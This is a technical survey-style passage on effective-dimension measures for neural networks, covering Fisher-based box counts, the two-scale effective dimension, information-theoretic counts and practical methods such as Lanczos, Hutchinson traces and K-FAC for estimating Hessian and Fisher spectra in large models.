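The count first became widely known through quantum computing. A quantum neural network is a circuit on a quantum computer in which adjustable rotation angles serve as weights. In *The power of quantum neural networks*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020) compared such circuits with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters, at most 100. In one comparison with 40 parameters, they drew 100 random parameter settings for each model and averaged the Fisher spectra. Most of the ordinary network's eigenvalues were around $10^{-14}$, which is effectively zero, and a few were very large. The quantum network's eigenvalues were spread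 much more evenly, and it had the highest effective dimension at every sample size tried.

Abbas and colleagues also trained models with eight parameters on two classes of the Iris flower dataset, and the quantum network reached the lowest average loss over 100 runs. They concluded that well-designed quantum networks have more capacity and train faster, but eight parameters and a very easy dataset are weak evidence for such a general claim. Pastori, Eyring and Schwabe (2025), in *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models*, later checked the link between high effective dimension and fast training. They used sums of sines and cosines, a form that covers a broad class of quantum networks, and built models whose effective dimension they could adjust. A higher effective dimension generally helped if the model had no bias towards the function it had to learn. If it did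 have that bias, a lower effective dimension was better, because gradient descent had fewer irrelevant directions to explore.

The 2020 work on quantum networks also changed the formula slightly. In place of $n/2\pi$ it has

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma\, n}{2\pi\log n}$$

with a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Both changes are there to make a generalisation bound work. The proof covers the parameter space with boxes and considers the model at the centre of each. For one fixed model, the probability that its training loss is misleading falls exponentially with $n$. Adding up these probabilities over all the boxes bounds the probability that any model in the space is misleading, and the number of boxes is roughly $\kappa^{d_{\text{eff}}/2}$. For a loss that changes at a limited rate, the result is

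$$P\left(\max_\theta |R(\theta)-R_n(\theta)| \ge \frac{4M}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\right) \le c\,\kappa^{d_{\text{eff}}/2}\exp\left(-\frac{16\pi M^2\log n}{B^2\gamma}\right)$$

where $R$ is the expected risk, $R_n$ is the empirical risk, $B$ is the range of the loss and $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters. The factor $c$ depends on $d$ and on $\Lambda$, a limit explained below.

The theorem assumes that every parameter lies between $-1$ and 1, that the predicted probabilities change at a limited rate, and that $\hat F$ has full rank at every setting. It also assumes that the gradient of $\log\hat F$, the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the logarithms of the eigenvalues, never exceeds $\Lambda$. An eigenvalue can then change only by a limited factor across the parameter space. It cannot fall from 1 to 0, because its logarithm would have to fall to minus infinity.

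Ordinary networks violate this condition. Setting all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit to zero makes its incoming weights irrelevant, so the Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues there, and the cube from $-1$ to 1 always contains such settings. Abbas and colleagues call the condition rather strong. To avoid it, they cut the parameter space into small pieces and replace the model with a copy that is linear on each piece, so that the Fisher matrix is constant within a piece. The resulting bound and its effective dimension apply to this copy.

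The full-rank assumption is awkward even for models that satisfy it. As $n$ grows, the effective dimension tends to the largest rank that the Fisher matrix has anywhere in the parameter space, which under this assumption is the raw parameter count. The right side of the bound then vanishes as $n$ grows only if $\gamma$ is at most about $32\pi M^2/(dB^2)$, so $\gamma$ must shrink as the model grows. With $M = B = 1$ and 100,000 parameters, this maximum is about 0.001, and the guaranteed gap, $4/\sqrt{\kappa}$, drops below 1 only at about 1.4 million examples. The gap for such a loss can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative until there are about 14 examples per parameter.

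Abbas and colleagues also use a ribbon coiled into a tight spiral to illustrate why the count need not increase with $n$. The ribbon looks like a disc at low resolution, a line at medium resolution and a surface at high resolution. This illustrates box-counting well, but it does not describe their formula, because coiling a ribbon does not change distances measured along it. A coiled ribbon and a straight one therefore have the same Fisher matrix and the same effective dimension. In the table above, the count fell and rose again for a matrix that was constant everywhere.

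### The local version

The average over the whole parameter space includes many settings that training never reaches, and the most complex settings raise it disproportionately. Suppose $\kappa = 100$, one setting in every hundred has 50 effective directions, and the rest have 30. The formula then averages one copy of $\kappa^{25}$ with ninety-nine copies of $\kappa^{15}$ and gives an effective dimension of 48, although a typical setting has 30 effective directions.

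*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts the count to a ball around the trained parameters $\theta^\star$. The formula is the same except that the integral, volume and average trace are computed over the ball, whose radius $\varepsilon$ must be larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This radius is an ordinary distance in parameter space, unrelated to the side of a box. The global and local versions agree if the Fisher matrix is constant. The local version depends on the training algorithm, because training determines $\theta^\star$.

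The local bound multiplies the guaranteed gap by $\varepsilon$, making it $4M\varepsilon/\sqrt{\kappa}$, and multiplies the exponent by $\varepsilon^2$. The factor in front becomes $c\,(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d$. The other assumptions are the same as in the global theorem, including full rank and the limit on $\log\hat F$.

To show that the bound is useful, Abbas and colleagues evaluate it for a network with about 100,000 parameters trained on MNIST, using $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$, $\gamma = 0.003$ and $M = B = 1$. For a million examples, the local effective dimension is 25,285 and the guaranteed gap is 0.00068. They report that the logarithm of the right side is $-91{,}345$, which would make a failure practically impossible.

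These numbers do not follow from the inequality. With $\varepsilon^2 = 1/n$ the exponent is only about $-0.23$, while $\kappa^{d_{\text{eff}}/2}$ has a logarithm of about 44,800. The right side is therefore vastly larger than 1 and places no limit on the probability. The stated gap of 0.00007 for ten million examples is also smaller than ordinary sampling error would be if a model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples, since its average over ten million examples would then vary by about 0.0001. Using a ball of radius 1 would make the right side tiny, assuming the same count and a Fisher matrix that is constant within the ball, but the guaranteed gap at a million examples would then be 0.68, for a loss whose whole range is 1.

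### The two-scale effective dimension

Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, set out to prove a bound without the condition on $\log\hat F$. (The mathematician Alessio Figalli is a co-author of this work and of the three papers on box counts above.) Their two-scale effective dimension, or 2sED, is

$$d_\zeta(\varepsilon) = \zeta d + (1-\zeta)\,\frac{\log \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\det\big(I+\varepsilon^{\zeta-1}\hat F(\theta)^{1/2}\big)\right]}{|\log \varepsilon^{\zeta-1}|}$$

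where $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, $\zeta$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the parameter space. The result is a weighted average of the raw parameter count and a Fisher term. The Fisher term contains the square root of $\hat F$, whose eigenvalues are $\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}$. With $\zeta = 0$ it is a slight variant of the global count, with $1+\sqrt{\hat\lambda}/\varepsilon$ as the number of boxes in place of $\sqrt{1+\hat\lambda/\varepsilon^2}$.

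The two scales come from the covering argument. The Fisher matrix changes across the parameter space, so a box shaped for one setting does not suit a distant one. Datres and colleagues first cut the space into cubes of side $\varepsilon^\zeta$ and then cover each cube with Fisher balls of radius $\varepsilon$, using the matrix at one point of the cube. To handle flat directions, they raise every eigenvalue below $\varepsilon^{2-2\zeta}$ to that value.

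Within a cube the matrix changes by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^\zeta$. Relative to the smallest permitted eigenvalue, that change is a multiple of $\varepsilon^{3\zeta-2}$, which stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks only if $\zeta$ is at least 2/3. There are $\varepsilon^{-\zeta d}$ cubes and each needs at least one ball, which gives the term $\zeta d$.

The theorem assumes the following:

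- the predicted probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters;
- the model's probability densities and the true one all lie between two positive constants;
- $\hat F$ itself, and not its logarithm, changes at a limited rate;
- the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate;
- $\zeta$ is at least 2/3.

An eigenvalue may now fall to zero. With $\varepsilon_n = (\log n/\gamma n)^{3/8}$ and constants $C$, $H$ and $K$ that depend on the model, the bound for large enough $n$ is

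$$P\left(\max_\theta|R(\theta)-R_n(\theta)| \ge C\varepsilon_n\right) \le H\,\varepsilon_n^{-d_\zeta(\varepsilon_n)}\,n^{-K/\gamma}$$

Dropping the condition on $\log\hat F$ weakens the bound. The guaranteed gap shrinks with the power 3/8 of the sample size, instead of 1/2 as in the earlier bound, so halving it takes more than six times as much data rather than about four times. The measure also has a floor of two-thirds of the parameter count. For a model with a million parameters and a Fisher rank never above 1,000, the 2sED with $\zeta = 2/3$ tends to 667,000 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. As before, $\gamma$ must be smaller than a constant divided by $d$. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee a meaningful bound at finite $n$ only if $n$ is large enough for the model not to be overparameterised. Large networks usually are overparameterised, so the theorem applies to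 them but doesn't guarantee a meaningful bound.

### One layer at a time

Computing the Fisher term requires all the eigenvalues of a $d\times d$ matrix, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Datres and colleagues reduce the work by treating a network as a chain of layers and adding a little random noise to the output of each. If the outputs of all the layers are treated as observed data, the Fisher matrix splits into separate blocks, one for each layer, and its determinant is the product of the blocks' determinants. For a network with layers of 54, 13, 11, 9 and 7 units, which has 1,007 weights, the largest block has only 702 rows.

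The blocks still depend on one another, because the parameters of early layers affect the inputs of later ones. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and this inequality gives a lower bound on the 2sED, with one more term for each added layer. Datres and colleagues call this bound the lower 2sED. In tests on a network with 976 weights and a convolutional network with 4,493, it was almost indistinguishable from the full 2sED at every $\varepsilon$ plotted. The amount of added noise made a negligible difference.

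Treating hidden layers as observed changes what the measure counts. Some directions of a linear network are flat only because a change in one layer cancels a change in the next. The outputs of the hidden layer between them still vary along such a direction, so the block for that layer has curvature there. The layered version therefore counts some directions that do not affect the final predictions.

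The main experiment compares readings taken before training with the training loss reached afterwards. Three small networks classified forest cover types from 54 input features, and Datres and colleagues estimated each reading from 100 data samples and 100 random parameter settings. All three had about 1,000 weights:

| Layer widths | Weights | Lower 2sED | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54-16-7 | 976 | highest at larger $\varepsilon$ | lowest with 10,000 examples |
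| 54-13-11-9-7 | 1,007 | highest at smaller $\varepsilon$ | lowest with 100,000 examples |
| 54-10-2-10-25-7 | 1,005 | lowest throughout | |

Datres and colleagues expected the third network to do worst, because all the information has to pass through a layer of two units. The other two networks' curves cross, and since more data correspond to a finer resolution, the network whose curve is higher at small $\varepsilon$ should fit better once there are enough examples, which it did. Datres and colleagues report consistent results for convolutional networks with 4,493 to 10,041 parameters on two image datasets.

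All the readings use $\zeta = 0$, although the theorem requires at least 2/3. Datres and colleagues argue that the term $\zeta d$ adds nearly the same amount to networks of nearly the same size, which leaves the Fisher term as the informative part. But $\zeta$ also changes the resolution. The definition implies

$$d_\zeta(\varepsilon) = \zeta d + (1-\zeta)\,d_0(\varepsilon^{1-\zeta})$$

so for networks of equal size, curves that cross at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with $\zeta = 0$ would cross at 0.001 with $\zeta = 2/3$. These networks differ slightly in size, and the 31 extra weights of the second would give it a head start of about 21 over the first. No theorem therefore covers the measure that matched the training curves.

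Sample size is another limit, because with 100 samples the estimated Fisher matrix has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, far fewer than the number of weights. The absolute values therefore mean little, but the ranking may still hold, since Datres and colleagues found their curves stable when they varied the number of samples. The experiment also compared the readings only with training loss, not with performance on new examples. Higher readings went with lower loss, which is evidence about how well a network can fit its data. Even so, at least one optimiser now takes 2sED as an input.

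### How a count can exceed the number of parameters

For the running spectrum at a single parameter point, the Fisher term with $\zeta = 0$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\log\big(1+\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}/\varepsilon\big)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

and the square roots of the rescaled eigenvalues are 2.12, 0.671, 0.212, 0.0671 and 0.0212. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the sum is 3.03, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 3.44. It tends to 5, but very slowly. For small $\varepsilon$ it is close to $5 - 7.75/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so it reaches 4.9 at an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-34}$. For realistic amounts of data, the limit is irrelevant.

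The count can also approach its limit from above. If all five curvatures are equal, every rescaled eigenvalue is 1 and each direction contributes $\log(1+x)/\log x$, with $x = 1/\varepsilon$, which is greater than 1 for every $x$ above 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives 11 boxes along each side instead of 10, and the five parameters count as 5.21. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it gives 3 boxes instead of 2, and they count as 7.92. The earlier formula has the same defect in a milder form, and Berezniuk and colleagues note that it gives slightly more than $d$ when $\hat F$ is the identity matrix.

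Rescaling the matrix causes larger errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the steepest direction of the running example contributes 1.35 because its curvature is 4.5 times the average, whereas no direction can contribute more than 1 in MacKay's formula. Adding five parameters that have no effect doubles $d$ and every rescaled eigenvalue, which raises the count from 3.03 to 3.52. Padding the same model to five million parameters raises the count at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 16.6, although only five directions have any curvature. The count still falls to 5 as $\varepsilon \to 0$.

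Making the steepest direction a hundred times steeper has the opposite effect. It lowers the count from 3.03 to 1.73, because it raises the average and so shrinks the other rescaled eigenvalues. The same change barely affects MacKay's count. The rescaling keeps the box count the same when the units of all the parameters change by the same factor, but it also makes each direction's contribution depend on all the others.

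### Counting in units of information

Two papers from 2025 reach related counts through information theory, without rescaling the Fisher matrix. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, starts from the mutual information $I$ between the parameters and the data, which is how far, on average, the data move the posterior away from the prior. In a regular model with $d$ parameters and a fixed prior, $I$ grows like $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. Each direction thus supplies about $\tfrac12\log n$, and dividing by that amount gives a count:

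$$d_{\text{eff}}(n) = \frac{2I}{\log n}$$

For linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior of precision $z$, $2I$ equals $\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_i/z)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the total loss. This has the same form as the box count, with the prior precision in place of the rescaling. Banerjee proves that the rate at which $I$ grows with the logarithm of the prior-to-noise ratio equals the ridge degrees of freedom, which is the same sum as MacKay's count. The information is therefore that count added up over all scales, from a prior so narrow that the data cannot change it, up to the actual prior.

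Banerjee's count doesn't change under any one-to-one change of parameters, provided that the prior changes with them, and it adds up over independent experiments of the same size. But Banerjee warns that it need not be a whole number, rise steadily with $n$ or stay below the number of parameters. With the running spectrum as the curvatures of the average loss, noise variance 1, $n = 100$ and $z = 1$, Banerjee's count is 5.17 and MacKay's is 4.40. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 100 increases Banerjee's count to 10.0 for the same five parameters, because a vaguer prior leaves more to learn and the count measures the amount learned in units of one typical parameter.

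Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, count each direction in parameter space as one parameter or none. Their learner averages the predictions of all the models in a class, weighted by how well each explains the data. Its regret is its average extra log-loss compared with a predictor that knows the true model. The regret is small if a large share of the parameter space gives nearly the same predictions as the truth. Near the true parameters, this region is an ellipsoid, long in flat directions and short in steep ones. In directions where the ellipsoid extends beyond the parameter space, which lies in a ball of radius $R$, the learner does not need data to narrow down the parameters. The effective number of parameters $k$ is the number of directions in which the ellipsoid fits inside the ball.

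A direction counts if its eigenvalue in the Fisher matrix for all $n$ observations together is above about $0.69\,k/R^2$, where $k$ is the number of directions counted. Because the threshold depends on $k$, we look for a value of $k$ at which exactly $k$ eigenvalues exceed it. For the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and $R^2 = 5$, the threshold at $k = 3$ is 0.42, and exactly three eigenvalues exceed it.

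For a learner that predicts a sequence one item at a time, the main part of the bound on the average regret is

$$\frac{k}{2n}\left(\log_2 n + \log_2 d\right)$$

The raw parameter count appears only inside a logarithm, so with $k = 1{,}000$ and a million observations, going from a million parameters to a billion raises this from 0.020 to 0.025 bits per item. Bounds that need $\gamma$ proportional to $1/d$ worsen much faster.

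For a learner that trains on $n$ independent examples and then predicts the next one, Feder and colleagues obtain about $k/2n$. The proof assumes that the posterior is approximately normal, that the Fisher matrix is nearly constant around the true parameters, and that the remaining eigenvalues, measured per example, are far below $k/(4nR^2)$. The last assumption can fail at any moderate $k$ for a power-law spectrum, which has no gap. All these bounds also assume that the true distribution belongs to the model class, and they apply to the weighted average of models. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating that average by training several networks with a noisy form of SGD and combining their predictions, but engineers usually train and use a single network.

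## Estimating the number on a real network

Every count in the last two sections is computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix, but for a large network that matrix is too big to store. The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries, which take up 90 petabytes as 32-bit numbers. For language models with billions of parameters, *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) puts the size of the Fisher matrix at 10¹⁸ to 10²² entries. Practical methods therefore only multiply the matrix by vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as two gradients.

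### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody has stored

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Two gradients, taken a small step $\varepsilon$ to either side, therefore give an estimate of it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors swamp their difference. Granziol and Juarev derive a best step of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 for 32-bit arithmetic, with an error near 10⁻⁵, and about 0.1 for a common 16-bit format, with an error of about 10⁻². Smaller steps worked better in their tests on Pythia-160M, where isolated large eigenvalues appeared clearly for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.01 and at 0.00001, the spectrum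 resembled that of a random matrix.

An exact method avoids $\varepsilon$ by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $v$, and differentiating the result. According to *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025), this doubles the memory needed for the network's intermediate values, and popular systems for splitting a large model across many processors do not support the second differentiation. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, one can compute $J^\top A J v$ by applying its factors from right to left, which requires similar resources.

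### Traces from random vectors

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian $H$ from Hessian-vector products. It draws a random vector $v$, whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and computes $v^\top H v$. The terms $v_iv_jH_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ average to zero, and $v_i^2$ is always 1, so the average over many vectors approaches the sum of the diagonal entries. Each random vector, or probe, needs one Hessian-vector product.

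The error is larger when a few directions dominate the spectrum. For probes with normally distributed entries, the variance of $v^\top Hv$ is $2\sum\lambda_i^2$, so the relative error of a single probe is $\sqrt{2/\text{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio. The running example, with curvatures 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, has a participation ratio of 1.22, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 164 probes.

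MacKay's count is also a trace, that of $H(H+zI)^{-1}$, and the same calculation gives a much smaller error for it. No direction contributes more than 1, so the relative error of one probe is at most $\sqrt{2/N_{\text{eff}}}$, or 4.5% for a network with 1,000 effective directions. However, applying the inverse takes many more products with $H$.

### The largest eigenvalues and what they leave out

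The Lanczos method estimates the eigenvalues of $H$ from repeated products with $H$. It starts by multiplying a random vector $q_1$ of length 1 by $H$. It then removes the part of the result that lies along $q_1$ and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get $q_2$. Multiplying $q_2$ by $H$, removing the parts along $q_1$ and $q_2$, and rescaling gives $q_3$, and so on. The coefficients of the removed parts and the lengths before rescaling fill a small matrix $T$, with one row per step and non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The eigenvalues of $T$, known as Ritz values, approximate those of $H$, starting with the most extreme. Running $m$ steps takes as much computation as $2m$ gradient evaluations.

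In exact arithmetic, the method only needs to store the last two vectors. With rounding errors, old directions reappear and the method finds the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates, called ghosts, can make a count include the same direction several times. Granziol saw several ghosts after only 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and advises staying below 20 steps. Storing all the vectors and removing their components from each new one prevents ghosts, but memory grows to $m$ copies of the model.

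Maddox and colleagues use Lanczos to compute only the leading eigenvalues, arguing that most of the rest are close to zero and add little to the count. That works if the spectrum has a gap. With the $1/j$ spectrum used earlier, where a million parameters gave a count of about 6,900, the 100 largest eigenvalues contribute only 95. An analyst who stops at 100 will report roughly 95 directions for any network of this kind, a result that depends more on the cutoff than on the network.

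### The whole density from a few hundred products

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same small matrix $T$ to describe the whole spectrum. Each Ritz value $\vartheta_i$ stands for a group of neighbouring eigenvalues. The squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of $T$ is a weight $\omega_i$, which estimates the fraction of all eigenvalues in the group. For a model with $k$ parameters the count is then

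$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx k\sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i\,\frac{\vartheta_i}{\vartheta_i+z}$$

averaged over $s$ random starting vectors, at a cost of $2sm$ gradient evaluations.

Replacing several different eigenvalues with their average makes the estimate too high, because $\lambda/(\lambda+z)$ flattens out as $\lambda$ grows. After one step, the method has only the mean curvature, which is 22.2 in the running example, and five directions with that curvature count as 4.78 at $z=1$ instead of 2.50. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the estimate from any given starting vector is too high at every depth until it becomes exact. Gauss-Radau quadrature, which forces one of the Ritz values to be zero, gives an estimate that is too low, so the two together bracket the answer. The table assumes a starting vector with equal components along all five eigenvectors.

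| Steps or eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalues only | Quadrature | Quadrature with one value fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.78 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.83 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.65 | 2.48 |

The box counts behave the same way, because $\log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda)$ also flattens out. With many parameters, the determinant in their definition is too large for a computer to represent, so Abbas and colleagues add up the logarithms for each parameter setting and subtract the largest total before taking exponentials and averaging.

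### One layer at a time

It takes less computation to ignore the interaction between layers and keep one block of the matrix for each layer. The layer-wise version of the two-scale count uses the same split. Even a single block can be too big, though. A layer with a 1,024 × 4,096 weight matrix has 4.2 million weights, so its block has 1.8 × 10¹³ entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) compresses the layer's Fisher block into two smaller matrices. For a single example, the gradient of the layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input vector $a$ and the vector $b$ of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The Fisher block is the average of $aa^\top \otimes bb^\top$ over examples, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. K-FAC approximates this average by averaging $aa^\top$ and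 $bb^\top$ separately and taking the Kronecker product of the results. The two averaged matrices have 17.8 million entries in total, and ordinary gradient computations supply the data for both. Multiplying each eigenvalue of one by each eigenvalue of the other gives the eigenvalues of the approximate block. A refinement called EKFAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but re-estimates the curvature along them.

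Dropping the interactions between layers always raises the count for a matrix without negative eigenvalues. An extreme example is a model that outputs the sum of a million parameters, with each parameter treated as its own layer. Dropping the interactions turns the matrix of ones into the identity matrix, and at $z=1$ the count rises from about one direction to 500,000.

Granziol and Juarev measured how strongly the layers interact in Qwen-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated the product with all but one layer's entries in the vector set to zero, and compared the two results for that layer. The average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.31. They call this a failure of the block-diagonal assumption, but it is partly due to the number of layers, since 27 small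 interactions can together outweigh one large block. A cosine of 0.31 implies that the layer's own block is roughly 1.7 times the size of a typical interaction block.

On a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the cosine was 0.004, though the vectors in that test were only a few thousandths long, so rounding noise may explain part of the result. By contrast, *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier reports of a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in the language models GPT-2 and OPT-125M, and of this structure disappearing in networks trained with squared error. The two findings are compatible if the diagonal blocks are the largest but do not outweigh all the others combined. In that case, a layer-wise count is still too high.

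Abbas and colleagues prove that a small error in the Fisher matrix causes only a small error in their effective dimension. Their bound on this error becomes infinite if the matrix has flat directions everywhere, so it gives no guarantee for the overparameterised networks on which people most need approximations.

The costs below are for one fixed set of data. A "vector" is a list as long as the model's parameters.

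| Method | Gradient evaluations | Extra memory | Error in MacKay's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson trace, $s$ probes | $2s$ | a few vectors | gives the trace only |
| Lanczos, leading eigenvalues | $2m$ | $m$ vectors | too low |
| Lanczos quadrature, $s$ probes | $2sm$ | $m$ vectors, or three with ghosts | too high if $m$ is small |
| K-FAC | about 1 | two small matrices per layer | too high from missing interactions, plus an error of either sign |

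### A count that cannot exceed the sample

All these methods also need a decision about how much data to use, and a small sample can fix the answer in advance. Suppose someone estimates the Fisher matrix from $m$ gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$, each from one example. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$ with $k$ rows. The estimate is

$$F_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m g_i g_i^\top = \frac{1}{m}\,GG^\top$$

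Any direction perpendicular to all $m$ gradients has zero curvature under $F_m$. There are at least $k-m$ independent directions of this kind, so $F_m$ has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues. The $m\times m$ matrix $G^\top G/m$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, which a computer can easily compute for a few thousand gradients.

The estimated count can be far off. Suppose 10,000 parameters all have a true curvature of 1, $z=1$, and the gradients are independent and normally distributed. The true count is 5,000.

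| Gradient samples | Estimated count |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 901 |
| 10,000 | 3,820 |
| 100,000 | 4,875 |

For small samples, the estimate is almost equal to the sample size $m$, and even with as many samples as parameters it is 24% too low. Real spectra fall off quickly, so they need fewer samples than this worst case. But an estimate close to $m$ suggests that the sample size is limiting it.

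Classification gives more than one gradient per example, because the Fisher matrix averages over every possible label. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) uses 1,500 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the small matrix has 15,000 rows. One combination of gradients per image cancels exactly, so the rank is at most 13,500. The paper checks whether the sample is large enough by increasing it and seeing whether the spectrum stabilises, and anyone who reports an effective dimension ought to do the same.

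K-FAC obscures this limit because each of its two factors has rank at most $m$, so their Kronecker product can have up to $m^2$ non-zero eigenvalues. As a result, 100 examples may appear to determine 10,000 directions, but the extra ones come from the assumption that inputs and slopes vary independently.

### Small batches exaggerate the steepest directions

Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and computed the 100 directions of highest curvature in the Gauss-Newton matrix for a batch of 512 training images (*Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, 2024). The curvature computed from the batch along these directions was about ten times the curvature computed from the entire training set. The overestimate was smaller with 2,048 images and larger for deeper or wider networks.

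The error comes from selection, much as the top scorers on one exam tend to do less well on the next. The steepest directions for one batch are steep partly because of the particular images in it, and another batch has different steepest directions. Separate batches had very similar spectra, so comparing those spectra would not have revealed the error.

Tatzel and colleagues propose finding the directions with one batch and measuring the curvature along them with another. This doubles the work, but in their experiments two batches of half the size gave much more reliable results than a single large one. The one-batch estimate of the largest eigenvalue is too high on average, while the two-batch estimate is on average no higher than the true value, since the direction it uses is not quite the one with the greatest curvature.

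The effect on MacKay's count depends on how much of the spectrum is included. A direction with a true curvature of 1 contributes 0.50 at $z=1$, but 0.91 if its measured curvature is ten times too high. A count based on the top 100 eigenvalues will therefore be too high, while a count over the whole spectrum will on average be too low. The trace of a batch's matrix is right on average, so if the curvature of the steep directions is overestimated, the curvature of the others is underestimated. The steep directions are already counted almost in full, so the overestimate adds little to the count, and the underestimate reduces it by more. This is why counting every eigenvalue of the small-sample matrices above gave 99 instead of 5,000.

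### True and empirical Fisher

Much published code computes the empirical Fisher, with the training labels, in place of the true one. The difference is easy to see for squared error. With $r_n$ the prediction error on example $n$, the two matrices are

$$F = \sum_n \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top, \qquad \tilde F = \sum_n r_n^2\,\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^\top$$

As the model fits the data, the errors go to zero and so does the empirical Fisher, even though the predictions remain just as sensitive to the parameters. If every error in the running example is 0.1, the empirical Fisher is a hundredth of the true one, and MacKay's count at $z=1$ drops from 2.50 to 0.60. If every error is 10, as might happen early in training, the count rises to 4.40. A count based on the empirical Fisher therefore depends on how well the model fits as well as on its complexity.

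The gap between the true and empirical Fisher is also large for a confident classifier trained with cross-entropy. With two classes, an example whose correct label has predicted probability 0.99 has weight 0.0099 in the true Fisher and 0.0001 in the empirical one.

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain that the empirical Fisher agrees with the Fisher only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. Large networks that fit their training sets almost perfectly fail the second condition. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as considerably less useful than the Fisher for measuring curvature.

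Saving computation is not a reason to use the empirical Fisher. Drawing a single label per example from the model's own predictions takes the same amount of computation and gives an estimate of the true Fisher that is right on average. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that people avoid this estimate because common software libraries make it inconvenient. They also warn that many statisticians use the name "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning researchers call the Fisher, so a reader has to check which formula is meant.

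### What to do with negative eigenvalues

MacKay's formula breaks down for negative curvature, and the quadrature also fails if a Ritz value falls near $-z$, where the fraction grows without bound. One fix is to set negative eigenvalues to zero, which treats directions of negative curvature as flat. Another is to take absolute values, which is worse because it treats those directions as determined by the data, although the parameters have not settled along them. A third is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, which Tatzel and colleagues describe as the usual practice where a method requires positive curvature.

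The third option has the strongest theoretical basis for counting, because it corresponds to a model that is linear in its parameters near the trained values, the case where the Bayesian derivation is exact. However, it changes the matrix, sometimes considerably in large models. Granziol found that the most negative eigenvalue for a language model with 70 billion parameters was about −82,000, while the largest positive one was 21,000.

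For Pythia-12B, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the measurement used a larger share of the model's training text. On Wikipedia text, more data made them smaller but did not remove them.

### Spectra of large language models

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, were the first to report power-law spectra in well-trained networks. Measurements on language models since then have traded size against depth:

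| Work | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Smallest curvature resolved, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | about 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | about 1/100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 150 million | 1,200 | about 1/1,440,000 |

The last column follows from a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. Negative eigenvalues make the resolution worse, because the method has to find both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle.

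One Hessian-vector product on Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, took three hours on eight H200 graphics processors. The entire project, including smaller experiments, used an estimated 1,440 processor-hours. Granziol and Juarev later cut the time for one product on a 32-billion-parameter model from 90 seconds with the earlier software to 22, and found that the Lanczos bookkeeping added less than 2% to the running time. Storing 1,200 vectors for the 70-billion-parameter model would still take about 336 terabytes.

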